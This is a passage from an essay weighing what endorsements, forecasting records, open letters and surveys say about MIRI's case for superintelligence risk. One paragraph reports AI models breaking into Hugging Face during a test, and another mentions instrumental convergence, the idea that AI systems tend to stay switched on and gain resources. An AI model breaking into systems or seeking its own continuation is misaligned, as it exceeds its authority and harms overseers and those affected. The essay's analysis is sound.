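Endorsers who disagree with the book are among the most useful for judging whether it deserves to be taken seriously. Tallinn has supported the organisation for years, and Tegmark is the president of FLI, so both had reasons to praise the book whatever its quality. Shanahan doubted its conclusion but still wrote publicly that its proposals deserved serious consideration, which he is unlikely to have done if he thought the book foolish. His endorsement is therefore better evidence than theirs that the book is worth taking seriously, but it is poor evidence that the argument is sound, because he doubted the conclusion.

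The praise is most useful to someone deciding what to read. In the example, the reader's estimate of the chance that the book is serious rises from 50% to 95%, which may be enough to justify spending a weekend on its 272 pages. For that decision, she only needs to trust that Bernanke would not recommend nonsense, even if she doesn't know whether he accepts the claim that a superintelligence would have the wrong goals, or whether he is competent to judge it.

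## Are famous and successful people good judges of technical claims?

Bernanke, Thiel and Kurzweil have each done something difficult well, so a reader may guess that they see through bad arguments more often than most people do. In the two-route model, this is a guess about *a*, namely that a sound argument is much more likely to convince them than an unsound one. There is no record of which arguments about superintelligence proved sound, so the closest substitute is research on forecasts, which events eventually prove right or wrong.

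### Fame and accuracy among political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years collecting forecasts from people who analysed politics and economics for a living. He and Dan Gardner describe the design in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011). Some 280 volunteers, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, made about 28,000 predictions on questions such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, and whether war would break out on the Korean peninsula. (Begley, in *Why pundits get things wrong*, gives the total as 82,361, probably because she counts the probability given to each possible answer separately.) Tetlock scored the predictions once the outcomes were known.

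The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Doctorates, policy experience and access to classified information made no difference. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that forecasting in their own field didn't help the experts either, though they did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Gardner and Tetlock think that extra knowledge stops improving forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. They describe the predictive value of doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes as "disconcertingly close to zero".

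Forecasting accuracy did vary with thinking style. The experts Tetlock called hedgehogs applied one big idea to everything and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Those he called foxes drew on many sources, qualified their claims and were less confident. The foxes did modestly better than chance, and the hedgehogs did worse than chance.

The hedgehogs also got more attention. Begley reports that the best predictor of accuracy was fame, and that the more the media celebrated an expert, the worse the expert's forecasts were. Tetlock, in *The problem with punditry*, attributes this to what audiences like. An expert who says that radical Islamists are about to seize control and send oil prices soaring makes better television than one who says that things will probably stay much as they are. Between 1985 and 2005, experts who specialised in good news gave their rosy ten-year scenarios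 an average probability of 65%, and 15% of them came true. Those who specialised in bad news gave their bleak scenarios 70%, and 12% came true, but few experts in either group faced consequences for being wrong.

Tetlock (2005) reports in *Expert Political Judgment* that balanced thinkers were less overconfident, with a correlation of .37, and less prominent, with a correlation of .28. A correlation of .28 means that thinking style accounts for only about 8% of the variation in prominence, so plenty of prominent experts must have been careful thinkers. Tetlock also thinks that causation runs both ways, because overconfident people may seek attention as well as attract it. Fame of this kind justifies slightly more suspicion, but not the assumption that a famous person is wrong.

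Tetlock's experts were also famous for commenting on events, whereas Bernanke and Kurzweil became famous for other work. Television producers' preference for confident guests does not explain why Bernanke became chair of the Federal Reserve. But publishers may have a similar preference when they choose praise for a book jacket, because confident praise sells more copies than hedged praise.

A bigger difference is that Tetlock tested predictions of events, while someone endorsing an argument about AI has to judge a chain of reasoning. The economist John Cochrane, replying to Gardner and Tetlock, offered a limited defence of hedgehogs on these lines. He thought that trying to track every influence on an economy leads to a muddle, and that a few basic principles are a better guide to policy. MIRI's case also rests on a few basic principles, and someone who is poor at predicting elections might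 still be good at finding a flaw in it. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that experts are very good at posing insightful questions and imagining possible futures, but not very good at forecasting. If that applies to prominent people generally, their endorsements are better evidence that AI risk deserves attention than that a particular account of it is right.

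### What a big win selects for

Investors and founders, unlike pundits, can point to money they made by being right when others were wrong. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that an accurate prediction of an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement. They derived this from a formal model of forecasting and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*.

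In the field data, the experts who had won big by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters of interest rates and inflation over three years, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains why. Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who weigh the evidence properly seldom predict them, while those who overreact to every promising sign predict them often and are therefore right more often when one happens.

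Suppose, for example, that 5 out of 100 start-ups will become hits. A careful investor backs 5 of the 100, and a bold one backs 40. Each investment costs $1 million, and each hit returns $50 million.

| | Careful investor | Bold investor |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups backed | 5 | 40 |
| Hits among them | 2 | 4 |
| Failures backed | 3 | 36 |
| Hits missed | 3 | 1 |
| Mistakes out of 100 | 6 | 37 |
| Profit | $95 million | $160 million |

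The bold investor makes six times as many mistakes but ends up much richer. She backed four of the five famous companies, so journalists will write about her more often. If there are equal numbers of the two types of investor, two thirds of the backers of any given hit will be bold.

It makes sense for her to back many companies that will probably fail when a hit pays 50 times the stake, just as it made sense for the donor in the earlier example to back a project with a tiny chance of success. She also has some ability, because 10% of the start-ups she backs succeed, against 5% of all start-ups. But a reader who trusted her over the careful investor because she is richer would learn much less about whether a particular start-up will succeed. The careful investor backs 40% of hits and about 3% of failures, a likelihood ratio of 12.7, while the bold investor backs 80% of hits and 38% of failures,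 a ratio of 2.1.

Success can also come from luck. If 1,000 investors with no skill each backed ten start-ups, and each start-up had a 5% chance of success, about 11 or 12 of the investors would have three or more successes. They may sincerely believe they have a gift, and anyone who looks only at successful investors will find them in that group.

Denrell and Fang's field evidence is weaker than their model. A critic at Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, objects that the data run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that he had never seen their measure of extreme forecasts before. Three years is short enough that a few unusual quarters could make bold forecasters look better or worse than they are. The forecasters were also predicting inflation and interest rates, not choosing companies. According to Warwick Business School, Denrell extends the conclusion to entrepreneurs, but he reasons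 from the mechanism rather than from a record of entrepreneurs' predictions. The mechanism seems likely to apply to them, because starting a company usually means betting heavily on an outcome that most people think improbable.

Inventors may be better judges than investors, since they know from experience what it takes to make an idea work. *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* tested a similar idea in the circus. It asked 339 circus professionals to predict how audiences would like new acts, which 13,248 audience members then rated. People who created acts predicted the success of other people's new ideas better than managers did, but they had no such advantage with their own. Creators who had succeeded with a poor idea also lost their advantage in judging other people's. Circus acts are very different from arguments about machine goals, however, partly because performers learn from the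 applause within minutes whether an act works.

### Checking a record: Kurzweil's predictions

Readers can sometimes check a person's past predictions against what happened instead of guessing from fame or wealth. Kurzweil is unusually well suited to this check because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many predictions for 2009 and 2019.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", mostly because they were only a few years from coming true, for a total of 127, or 86%. He rated 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

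In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked other people to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He divided the predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them in random order on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. They also accepted predictions that came true up to two years late. Malo Bourgon, who later became MIRI's chief executive, organised a second group of volunteers through a site called Youtopia. Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, graded a different list of Kurzweil's predictions, one from Wikipedia that an admirer had cited as proof of his accuracy.

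| Grader | Predictions | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | Not given |

Part of the gap comes from Kurzweil's generous reading of his own predictions. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery by 2009. He counts this as true because people carried smartphones in their shirt pockets and wore small music players as pins. Most people in 1999 would have expected something more impressive.

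Another part comes from how the graders divide up the text. In the comments on Armstrong's post, one volunteer described grading Kurzweil's predictions that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so the passage scored 50% even though its only interesting claim was wrong.

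Even the lower scores may be respectable, because specific predictions about technology ten years ahead usually fail. Armstrong considers a 30% success rate much better than chance, but nobody has calculated what success rate chance would produce for such a varied list. Several of the predictions also depend on the same trend in computing power, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The poor self-assessment matters for an endorsement because a person who grades his own misses as hits has little chance to learn from them, and readers should discount his stated confidence.

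Luu thinks this is what went wrong. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and predicted that within a decade they would be gaining more than a year every year. The actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil kept making predictions by the same method after the earlier ones had failed.

These scores do not settle how much Kurzweil's opinion of an AI risk argument should count. He did best where he could extend a trend in computing, but arguments about what goals a machine will have don't depend on extending a trend. His most famous forecast, that machines will match human intelligence by 2029, is not yet due, though it looks much less eccentric now than it did in 1999. If it comes true, it will be a striking success for his view of how fast AI would advance, but it will not show that he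 was right to expect humans and machines to merge safely, which is where he and Yudkowsky disagreed.

### Judging outside one's field

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgement in fields where they lack competence. One of the examples in his 2019 article "Epistemic Trespassing", published in *Mind*, is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then claimed that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and prevent colds. Medical researchers tested these claims in trials and did not find the promised benefits.

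According to Ballantyne, an expert who judges questions outside his own field may lack the evidence that specialists have, the skill to interpret it, or both. He may not notice what he lacks, because someone who doesn't know a field has a poor idea of what there is to know about it. Success makes this worse if it has taught him to trust his own judgement, as it may have taught Pauling, who had been right against the odds before.

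The blood-testing company Theranos shows how badly a group of eminent people can misjudge a technical claim. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003 and claimed that its machines could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Its directors included the former US secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, the former defence secretary William Perry, and the retired general James Mattis. Another director, the former senator Bill Frist, was a surgeon, but he specialised in transplants rather than blood testing. The Walton family, Rupert Murdoch and the family of Betsy DeVos each invested $100 million or more, and by 2014 the company was worth about $9 billion on paper.

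Theranos's machines could run only a few of the tests, and the company did most of its testing on ordinary commercial analysers. Investors could have discovered the problem by paying a laboratory to compare results from the same patients. Lisa Peterson, who handled the DeVos family's investment, testified at Elizabeth Holmes's trial that her firm feared losing its invitation to invest if it checked too much. In January 2022 the jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

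Holmes lied to these people, and a skilled liar can fool specialists too. But at least some specialists asked better questions. In *Bad Blood* (2018), John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the company, describes a meeting between Holmes and MedVenture Associates, an investment firm that concentrated on medical technology. The partners asked how her device worked, and when she could not satisfy them, she walked out. Their experience gave them a basis for judging her claims, whereas Shultz and Kissinger had to rely mostly on their impression of her.

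MIRI publishes its reasoning, so its endorsers can at least read the argument they are endorsing, and nothing suggests fraud. But Theranos's investors could have paid for a laboratory comparison, whereas MIRI's endorsers have no equivalent test to rely on if they skip the reasoning.

Some successful people do know the field they are judging. When Luu looked for forecasters with better records than the famous futurists, he settled on Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other early leaders of Microsoft, and on the software engineer Steve Yegge. Luu could not score the Microsoft predictions exactly because their dates were vague, but he thought they were uncannily good about which technologies would matter. He scored Yegge's predictions at 50%. He attributes these results to deep knowledge of the industry, constant discussion with other people who had it, and a steady supply of information that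 outsiders did not see. Luu admits that he chose these people from memory, so he may have remembered them because they turned out to be right.

People who fund or run AI companies can have the same advantages. Demis Hassabis is a researcher as well as a founder, and the head of a leading laboratory sees what its models can do months before the public does. An investor who has spent years talking to researchers may know more about the field than a professor in another branch of computer science. A good record in technology is therefore some evidence of good judgement about technology, especially if it consists of many predictions rather than one spectacular success. Because such people have to predict what machines will soon be able to do, their record is better evidence of their judgement on that than on whether anyone can give a superintelligence the right goals, a question that has never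 determined whether a company made money.

### Is AI expertise enough?

Listening only to people who work on AI may not solve the problem of experts judging claims outside their field, as when a general judges blood testing. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence and skills from more than one field. Whether advanced AI will end in disaster is such a question. It depends on machine learning, but also on the theory of rational choice, on how companies and governments behave under competition, and on arguments that a small number of people have developed outside mainstream AI research. An expert on training neural networks may never have studied those arguments.

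In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety ideas and their reactions to the field's main arguments. Of these experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. MIRI's claim that a superintelligence would compete with humans relies heavily on that idea. The experts who were least worried about AI also knew least about such concepts.

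The sample is small, and people can understand an idea without knowing its name. Andrew Barto, who signed the pause letter, had come to worry about badly specified objectives through his own research, not through AI safety literature. The link between familiarity and worry also doesn't show that the arguments are good. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out, while those who find the subject implausible don't read them.

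Field's result affects how much an expert's endorsement should count when a reader knows nothing else about her. Suppose one expert in five has studied the argument, and experts who have done so are convinced by 40% of sound arguments and 10% of unsound ones. The other four have only a general impression, and a quarter of such arguments appeal to them whether or not the arguments are sound. Even if none of the experts has any other reason to endorse, an endorsement from one picked at random has a likelihood ratio of 0.28 ÷ 0.22, or about 1.27, which raises the probability that the argument is sound from 20% to 24%. If the reader learns that this expert has studied the argument, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 50%. Knowing what she has read is more useful than knowing how often other scientists cite her.

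Experts' forecasts about AI are another test of their judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock now works, ran a tournament for 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about politics and economics. The two groups debated for months, and FRI paid for accuracy and for good arguments. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

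In 2025, FRI checked the forecasts on questions whose answers were by then known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Across the tournament as a whole, including questions unrelated to AI, the two groups were about equally accurate.

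FRI reported in 2026 that, judging by recent benchmark results, the median expert on its panel was still substantially underestimating AI progress. Anyone who relied on typical expert opinion in the past few years would have expected AI to be weaker today than it is. This counts a little in favour of those who warned that AI would advance quickly, including MIRI. It also weakens one reason for dismissing their argument, that most experts thought the machines it describes were a very long way off.

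The speed of AI progress is only one of the premises, though. An expert who misjudges how soon a machine will win a mathematics medal can still be right that its makers will be able to control it. In its tournament data, FRI found that people who had done well on the short-term questions were about as worried about extinction as people who had done badly.

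## What does the number of endorsers, large or small, tell us?

One endorsement is usually weak evidence, but weak evidence can add up. Suppose two strangers with nothing to gain endorse an argument, and each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2.97, as in the two-route model. If they judged it independently, the ratios multiply to about 8.8, and a reader who gave the argument a 20% chance of being sound should raise that to 69%. A third such endorsement would raise it to 87%. The verdicts are independent if, given whether the argument is sound, one endorser's verdict does not help to predict another's. If they are not independent, a reader who multiplies the ratios counts the same evidence several times.

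### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting large numbers of people is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a jury voting yes or no on a question that has a right answer. If the jurors judge independently and each has the same chance, above 50%, of being right, then a majority is more likely to be right than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. This is because individual mistakes tend to cancel out in a large group, so each juror's small advantage is enough to decide the vote. With jurors who are right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

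By the same arithmetic, if each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a jury of 101 is right about 2% of the time. A larger jury is therefore worse than a smaller one on a question that misleads most people, and nobody knows whether arguments about superintelligence mislead most people.

A list of endorsers also differs from a jury's vote because it leaves out the people who disagreed. The publisher's page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries praise from 33 people, but we don't know how many others considered the book and were not convinced.

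### Followers who would agree anyway

The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined the independence condition in his 2001 paper "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a reader knows the guru's opinion, what matters about a follower is this ratio:

P(follower agrees | guru agrees, claim true) ÷ P(follower agrees | guru agrees, claim false)

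A slavish follower is certain to endorse whatever the guru endorses, whether or not the arguments are sound. Both probabilities are therefore 1, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. Even a thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own endorsement, however sincere they are.

On Goldman's account, a follower's agreement adds some evidence even if she isn't completely independent of the guru, as long as she is more likely to disagree with him when he is wrong than when he is right. If she would agree with 95% of his true claims and 80% of his false ones, her agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.19. Tallinn learned the argument from the Singularity Institute, but his endorsement still added evidence because he had looked for a good rebuttal and might have rejected the argument if he had found one. A donor who supported the institute because Tallinn did would have added much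 less.

### How many independent endorsers is a list worth?

Most endorsers are neither slavish followers nor strangers to one another. A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how many independent endorsers they are worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of endorsers and r is the correlation between any two endorsers' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The formula comes from averaging estimates. If each estimate has an error variance of v, the average of n estimates has an error variance of v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n, while the average of m independent estimates has an error variance of v ÷ m. The effective number is the value of m that makes these two variances equal. The formula is exact for such averages but only a guide for endorsements, because they are not numerical estimates.

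| Endorsers | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between endorsers' judgements, r, is 0.3, 100 endorsers count as about three independent ones, and another 900 make almost no difference. The equivalent number of independent endorsers always stays below 1 ÷ r.

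The correction is very large when each endorsement is weak. An endorsement from the founder's old friend had a likelihood ratio of 1.27. If 100 people like her endorsed the argument independently, the combined ratio would be about 30 billion, which is far more than any list of names could justify. Counting them as 3.3 independent endorsers gives a ratio of about 2.2, which raises a reader's confidence in the argument from 20% to 35%.

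Endorsers can make correlated errors even if they have never met. They may all have read the same book, and if its argument contains a hard-to-spot mistake, most of them will miss it. They may also be reacting to the same news. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek in September 2026, the people who predict catastrophe from AI seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. Then OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test, other developers admitted similar incidents, and the worry went mainstream within about two months. MIRI's argument had hardly changed in that time. The incidents may be good evidence for parts of it, but a reader who already knows about them should not count them again each time a public figure reacts.

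Shared training can also lead researchers to make the same mistakes. Sutskever was Hinton's doctoral student, and both signed the extinction statement. But researchers with a common background can still disagree. Yann LeCun, who worked in Hinton's laboratory and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has repeatedly dismissed the fear of extinction. His dissent suggests that the correlation between leading researchers' views is well below 1. A reader who counts Hinton and Bengio should also count LeCun on the other side.

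### Information cascades

Copying can make a whole crowd wrong even if everyone in it is sensible. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this in 1992 as an informational cascade. Suppose people decide in turn whether to endorse an argument that is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each person forms a private opinion that is right 70% of the time, and each can see what earlier people decided but not why.

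1. The first person follows her own opinion.
2. The second also follows his own. If it conflicts with the first person's decision, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we assume that he trusts himself.
3. If the first two both endorsed the argument, the third should endorse it as well, even if she privately thinks it is unsound, because two opinions outweigh one.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have endorsed it in any case, so he learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

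If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the process starts again with the third person. The first two are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so about 16% of cascades go the wrong way. A majority of 100 people who each followed their own opinion would almost never be wrong, but in a cascade of 100 endorsements only the first two contain any information.

Open letters can lead later signatories to defer to earlier ones, because the organisers publish the names of those who have already signed. A researcher who hesitates over the text may sign after seeing Hinton's name. She may be right to trust him, but readers then learn little from her signature that they could not learn from his.

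One way to prevent copying is to collect opinions before people see each other's. MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative did this with 272 experts from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk anonymously, then saw how the others had reasoned, and revised their ratings over three rounds. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with an eminent colleague, but the later ratings are less independent than the first because the experts had read the same reasoning. They still did not converge on one main worry. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, appeared on only 26.8% of the experts' lists of their top three risks.

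### How many people did the organisation ask?

An organisation that publishes only favourable replies can produce an impressive list of endorsers for a weak argument. Suppose it asks 60 prominent people to endorse such an argument, and each has a 5% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. On average it would get three endorsements, and it has a 58% chance of getting three or more.

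To interpret those three names, a reader needs to know how many people the organisation asked. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of praising a sound argument and a 5% chance of praising an unsound one. Each endorsement then multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 0.20 ÷ 0.05, or 4, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84. The table shows how three endorsements should affect a reader who initially gives the argument a 20% chance of being sound, if everyone decides independently.

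| People asked | Refusals | Likelihood ratio | Reader moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 38 | 91% |
| 20 | 17 | 3.4 | 46% |
| 30 | 27 | 0.62 | 13% |
| 60 | 57 | 0.004 | Less than 0.1% |

Readers would see the same three endorsements in all four cases. If the organisation asked more than about 27 people, the endorsements and refusals together are evidence against the argument. The last row overstates the effect, because refusals also have shared causes, such as a busy season or a lawyer's standard advice. More refusals still weaken the case for the argument, though, and readers can't tell which row applies unless the organisation publishes the number of people it asked.

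Some organisations do disclose part of this. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published video interviews in 2026 with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade says it approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. It had filmed 22 interviews and so far published 12. From this, a viewer can tell that the interviews show what some insiders believe, but not how common the belief is.

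People can also select themselves, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates. Before a talk at Harvard, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something comparable. Their average answer was 50.5%, and the median fell in the 40–60% range. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. People who choose to attend a talk about human extinction probably take the idea more seriously than most, though self-selection may not explain the whole gap, since the Harvard question was worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later.

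### Lists of names and surveys

A survey that invites everyone in a defined group avoids some of these problems. The main one on this subject is by AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the latest round, carried out in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) dates the publication of these results to September 2026 and describes the method. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

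AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction, or to leave humanity disempowered in a similarly permanent and severe way. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18.3%. Different researchers received slightly different versions of the question. Across all 1,489 answers, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

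A list of signatories can't show what percentage of a field agrees with a statement. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* shows that hundreds of people were willing to sign its sentence. But 400 signatures could come from a field of 20,000 in which only 2% agree, or from one in which 80% agree and most were never invited to sign.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers, claims a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. It cites the 2023 survey of AI researchers and the "hundreds of luminaries" who signed the extinction statement. In the survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The survey is better evidence than the signatures because it also shows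 how many researchers gave a lower figure. A majority did, so the survey supports a claim of widespread concern better than one of consensus.

A response rate of 10% leaves plenty of room for bias, since worried researchers may be keener to answer. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion of the 2023 round, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, although he thought a difference that large implausible. In the later round, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of disaster. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, the share across the field would be 26%. If they were twice as likely, it would be 34%.

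AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to think the bias is smaller than this. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as the whole group, 5%, so enthusiasts for the subject did not produce the headline figure.

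But this also limits what the survey can show about a specific argument. A researcher who can barely remember thinking about superintelligence has not weighed MIRI's reasons for expecting it to have the wrong goals, so her 5% is a general impression. Thousands of such impressions, even from a representative sample, are good evidence of what researchers think but not that an argument is sound. Researchers' answers also depend on the wording. In the latest round, they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098.

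The other answers fit this reading. In the latest round, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. When asked about scenarios over the next 30 years, 46% said a very powerful AI with wrongly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for AI spreading false information. Respondents split almost evenly on what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. These figures support the claim that AI risk deserves attention, but give little support to a ban.

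AI Impacts' sample also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, where prominent endorsers are common, because those companies have published less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its addresses. The survey is better evidence of what the wider research community thought in late 2024 than of what people at those companies think now.

### Does a lack of endorsements count against an argument?

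In 2012 the Singularity Institute had few prominent endorsers. In the section reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, Karnofsky reasoned that such momentous claims should have won the support of more impressive people if the institute had made a good case for them. He also thought seeking endorsements would be a useful test for a charity that could not check its theories against results. He complained that when others rejected its arguments, the institute often seemed to blame their inferior rationality instead of improving the arguments.

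Muehlhauser agreed in his reply that the institute lacked impressive endorsements, apart from three "celebrity endorsements" on its new donation page. As far as he knew, it had not tried very hard to get them, but it was now trying harder. He was prouder that the latest edition of the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, spent several pages on AI risk and Friendly AI and discussed Yudkowsky's work. The institute had not selected this coverage from many replies, as it could with endorsements it requested, but a textbook can discuss an idea without endorsing it.

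The two-route model shows how much the missing endorsements should have mattered. A person stays silent if the argument does not convince her and she has no other reason to endorse it. For a fair judge who has weighed the argument:

P(silence | sound) = 0.6 × (1 − b)

P(silence | unsound) = 0.9 × (1 − b)

The factor 1 − b cancels, so the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67, whatever her other motives. Her silence should lower a reader's confidence from 20% to 14%.

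Most famous people had never considered the institute's argument, however. Suppose that one in ten had, and that b is 0.05 for all of them. Then:

P(silence | sound) = (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9) × 0.95 = 0.912

P(silence | unsound) = (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) × 0.95 ≈ 0.941

The ratio is now about 0.97, which lowers the reader's confidence only from 20% to 19.5%. This case is more realistic than the first, because Muehlhauser admitted that the institute had hardly asked anyone.

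If 100 such people were silent independently, the combined ratio would be about 0.05 and the reader's confidence would fall to about 1%. But their silences had common causes. They had not heard of the institute, considered machine intelligence science fiction, or saw that nobody else in their field discussed it. With a correlation of 0.3, the 100 silences again count as about three, and the reader's confidence stays at about 18%. People can copy neglect as easily as praise, and some of the better-placed people whose judgement Karnofsky relied on may themselves have been relying on their colleagues.

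Some people kept quiet although they took the argument seriously. Brian Tomasik, who began following the institute in 2006, recalls in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that he took the institute's ideas more seriously than Kurzweil's but was still embarrassed to mention them. If only half of the people whom the argument convinced would have said so publicly, the silence of a fair judge who had weighed it would have a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, instead of 0.67.

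Bad writing makes silence even weaker evidence against an argument. Muehlhauser agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, and not as clear or compelling as he would have liked. A sound argument that is badly explained might convince only 15% of careful readers instead of 40%. If an unsound argument still convinces 10%, a careful reader's silence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.85 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.94. Karnofsky's wording allows for this, since he inferred that the institute had not argued its claims well, and a badly argued claim may still be true.

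Muehlhauser's explanation makes the missing endorsements weaker evidence against the argument, but it also confirms Karnofsky's doubts about the institute's competence. A charity that wants the world to change course neglects part of its job if it barely tries to win over respected people.

Karnofsky had better evidence than silence, because the acquaintances he thought best able to evaluate the argument disagreed with it. By the same figures, the considered disagreement of one fair judge has a likelihood ratio of 0.67. If three people disagreed independently, the ratio would be 0.30, and a reader's confidence in the argument would fall from 20% to 7%. But these people knew Karnofsky and objected for much the same reasons as he did, so their disagreement was probably weaker evidence than that of three independent judges.

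### What happened to Karnofsky's inference

Even people who knew Karnofsky misread his silence about existential risk. *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) records a discussion he had in January 2014 with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, both from MIRI. Yudkowsky said he wasn't aware of Karnofsky ever going on the record at length about the subject. Muehlhauser said his last guess about Karnofsky's views had apparently been wrong. Karnofsky told them he was interested in global catastrophic risks and saw no very sharp line between those and existential ones.

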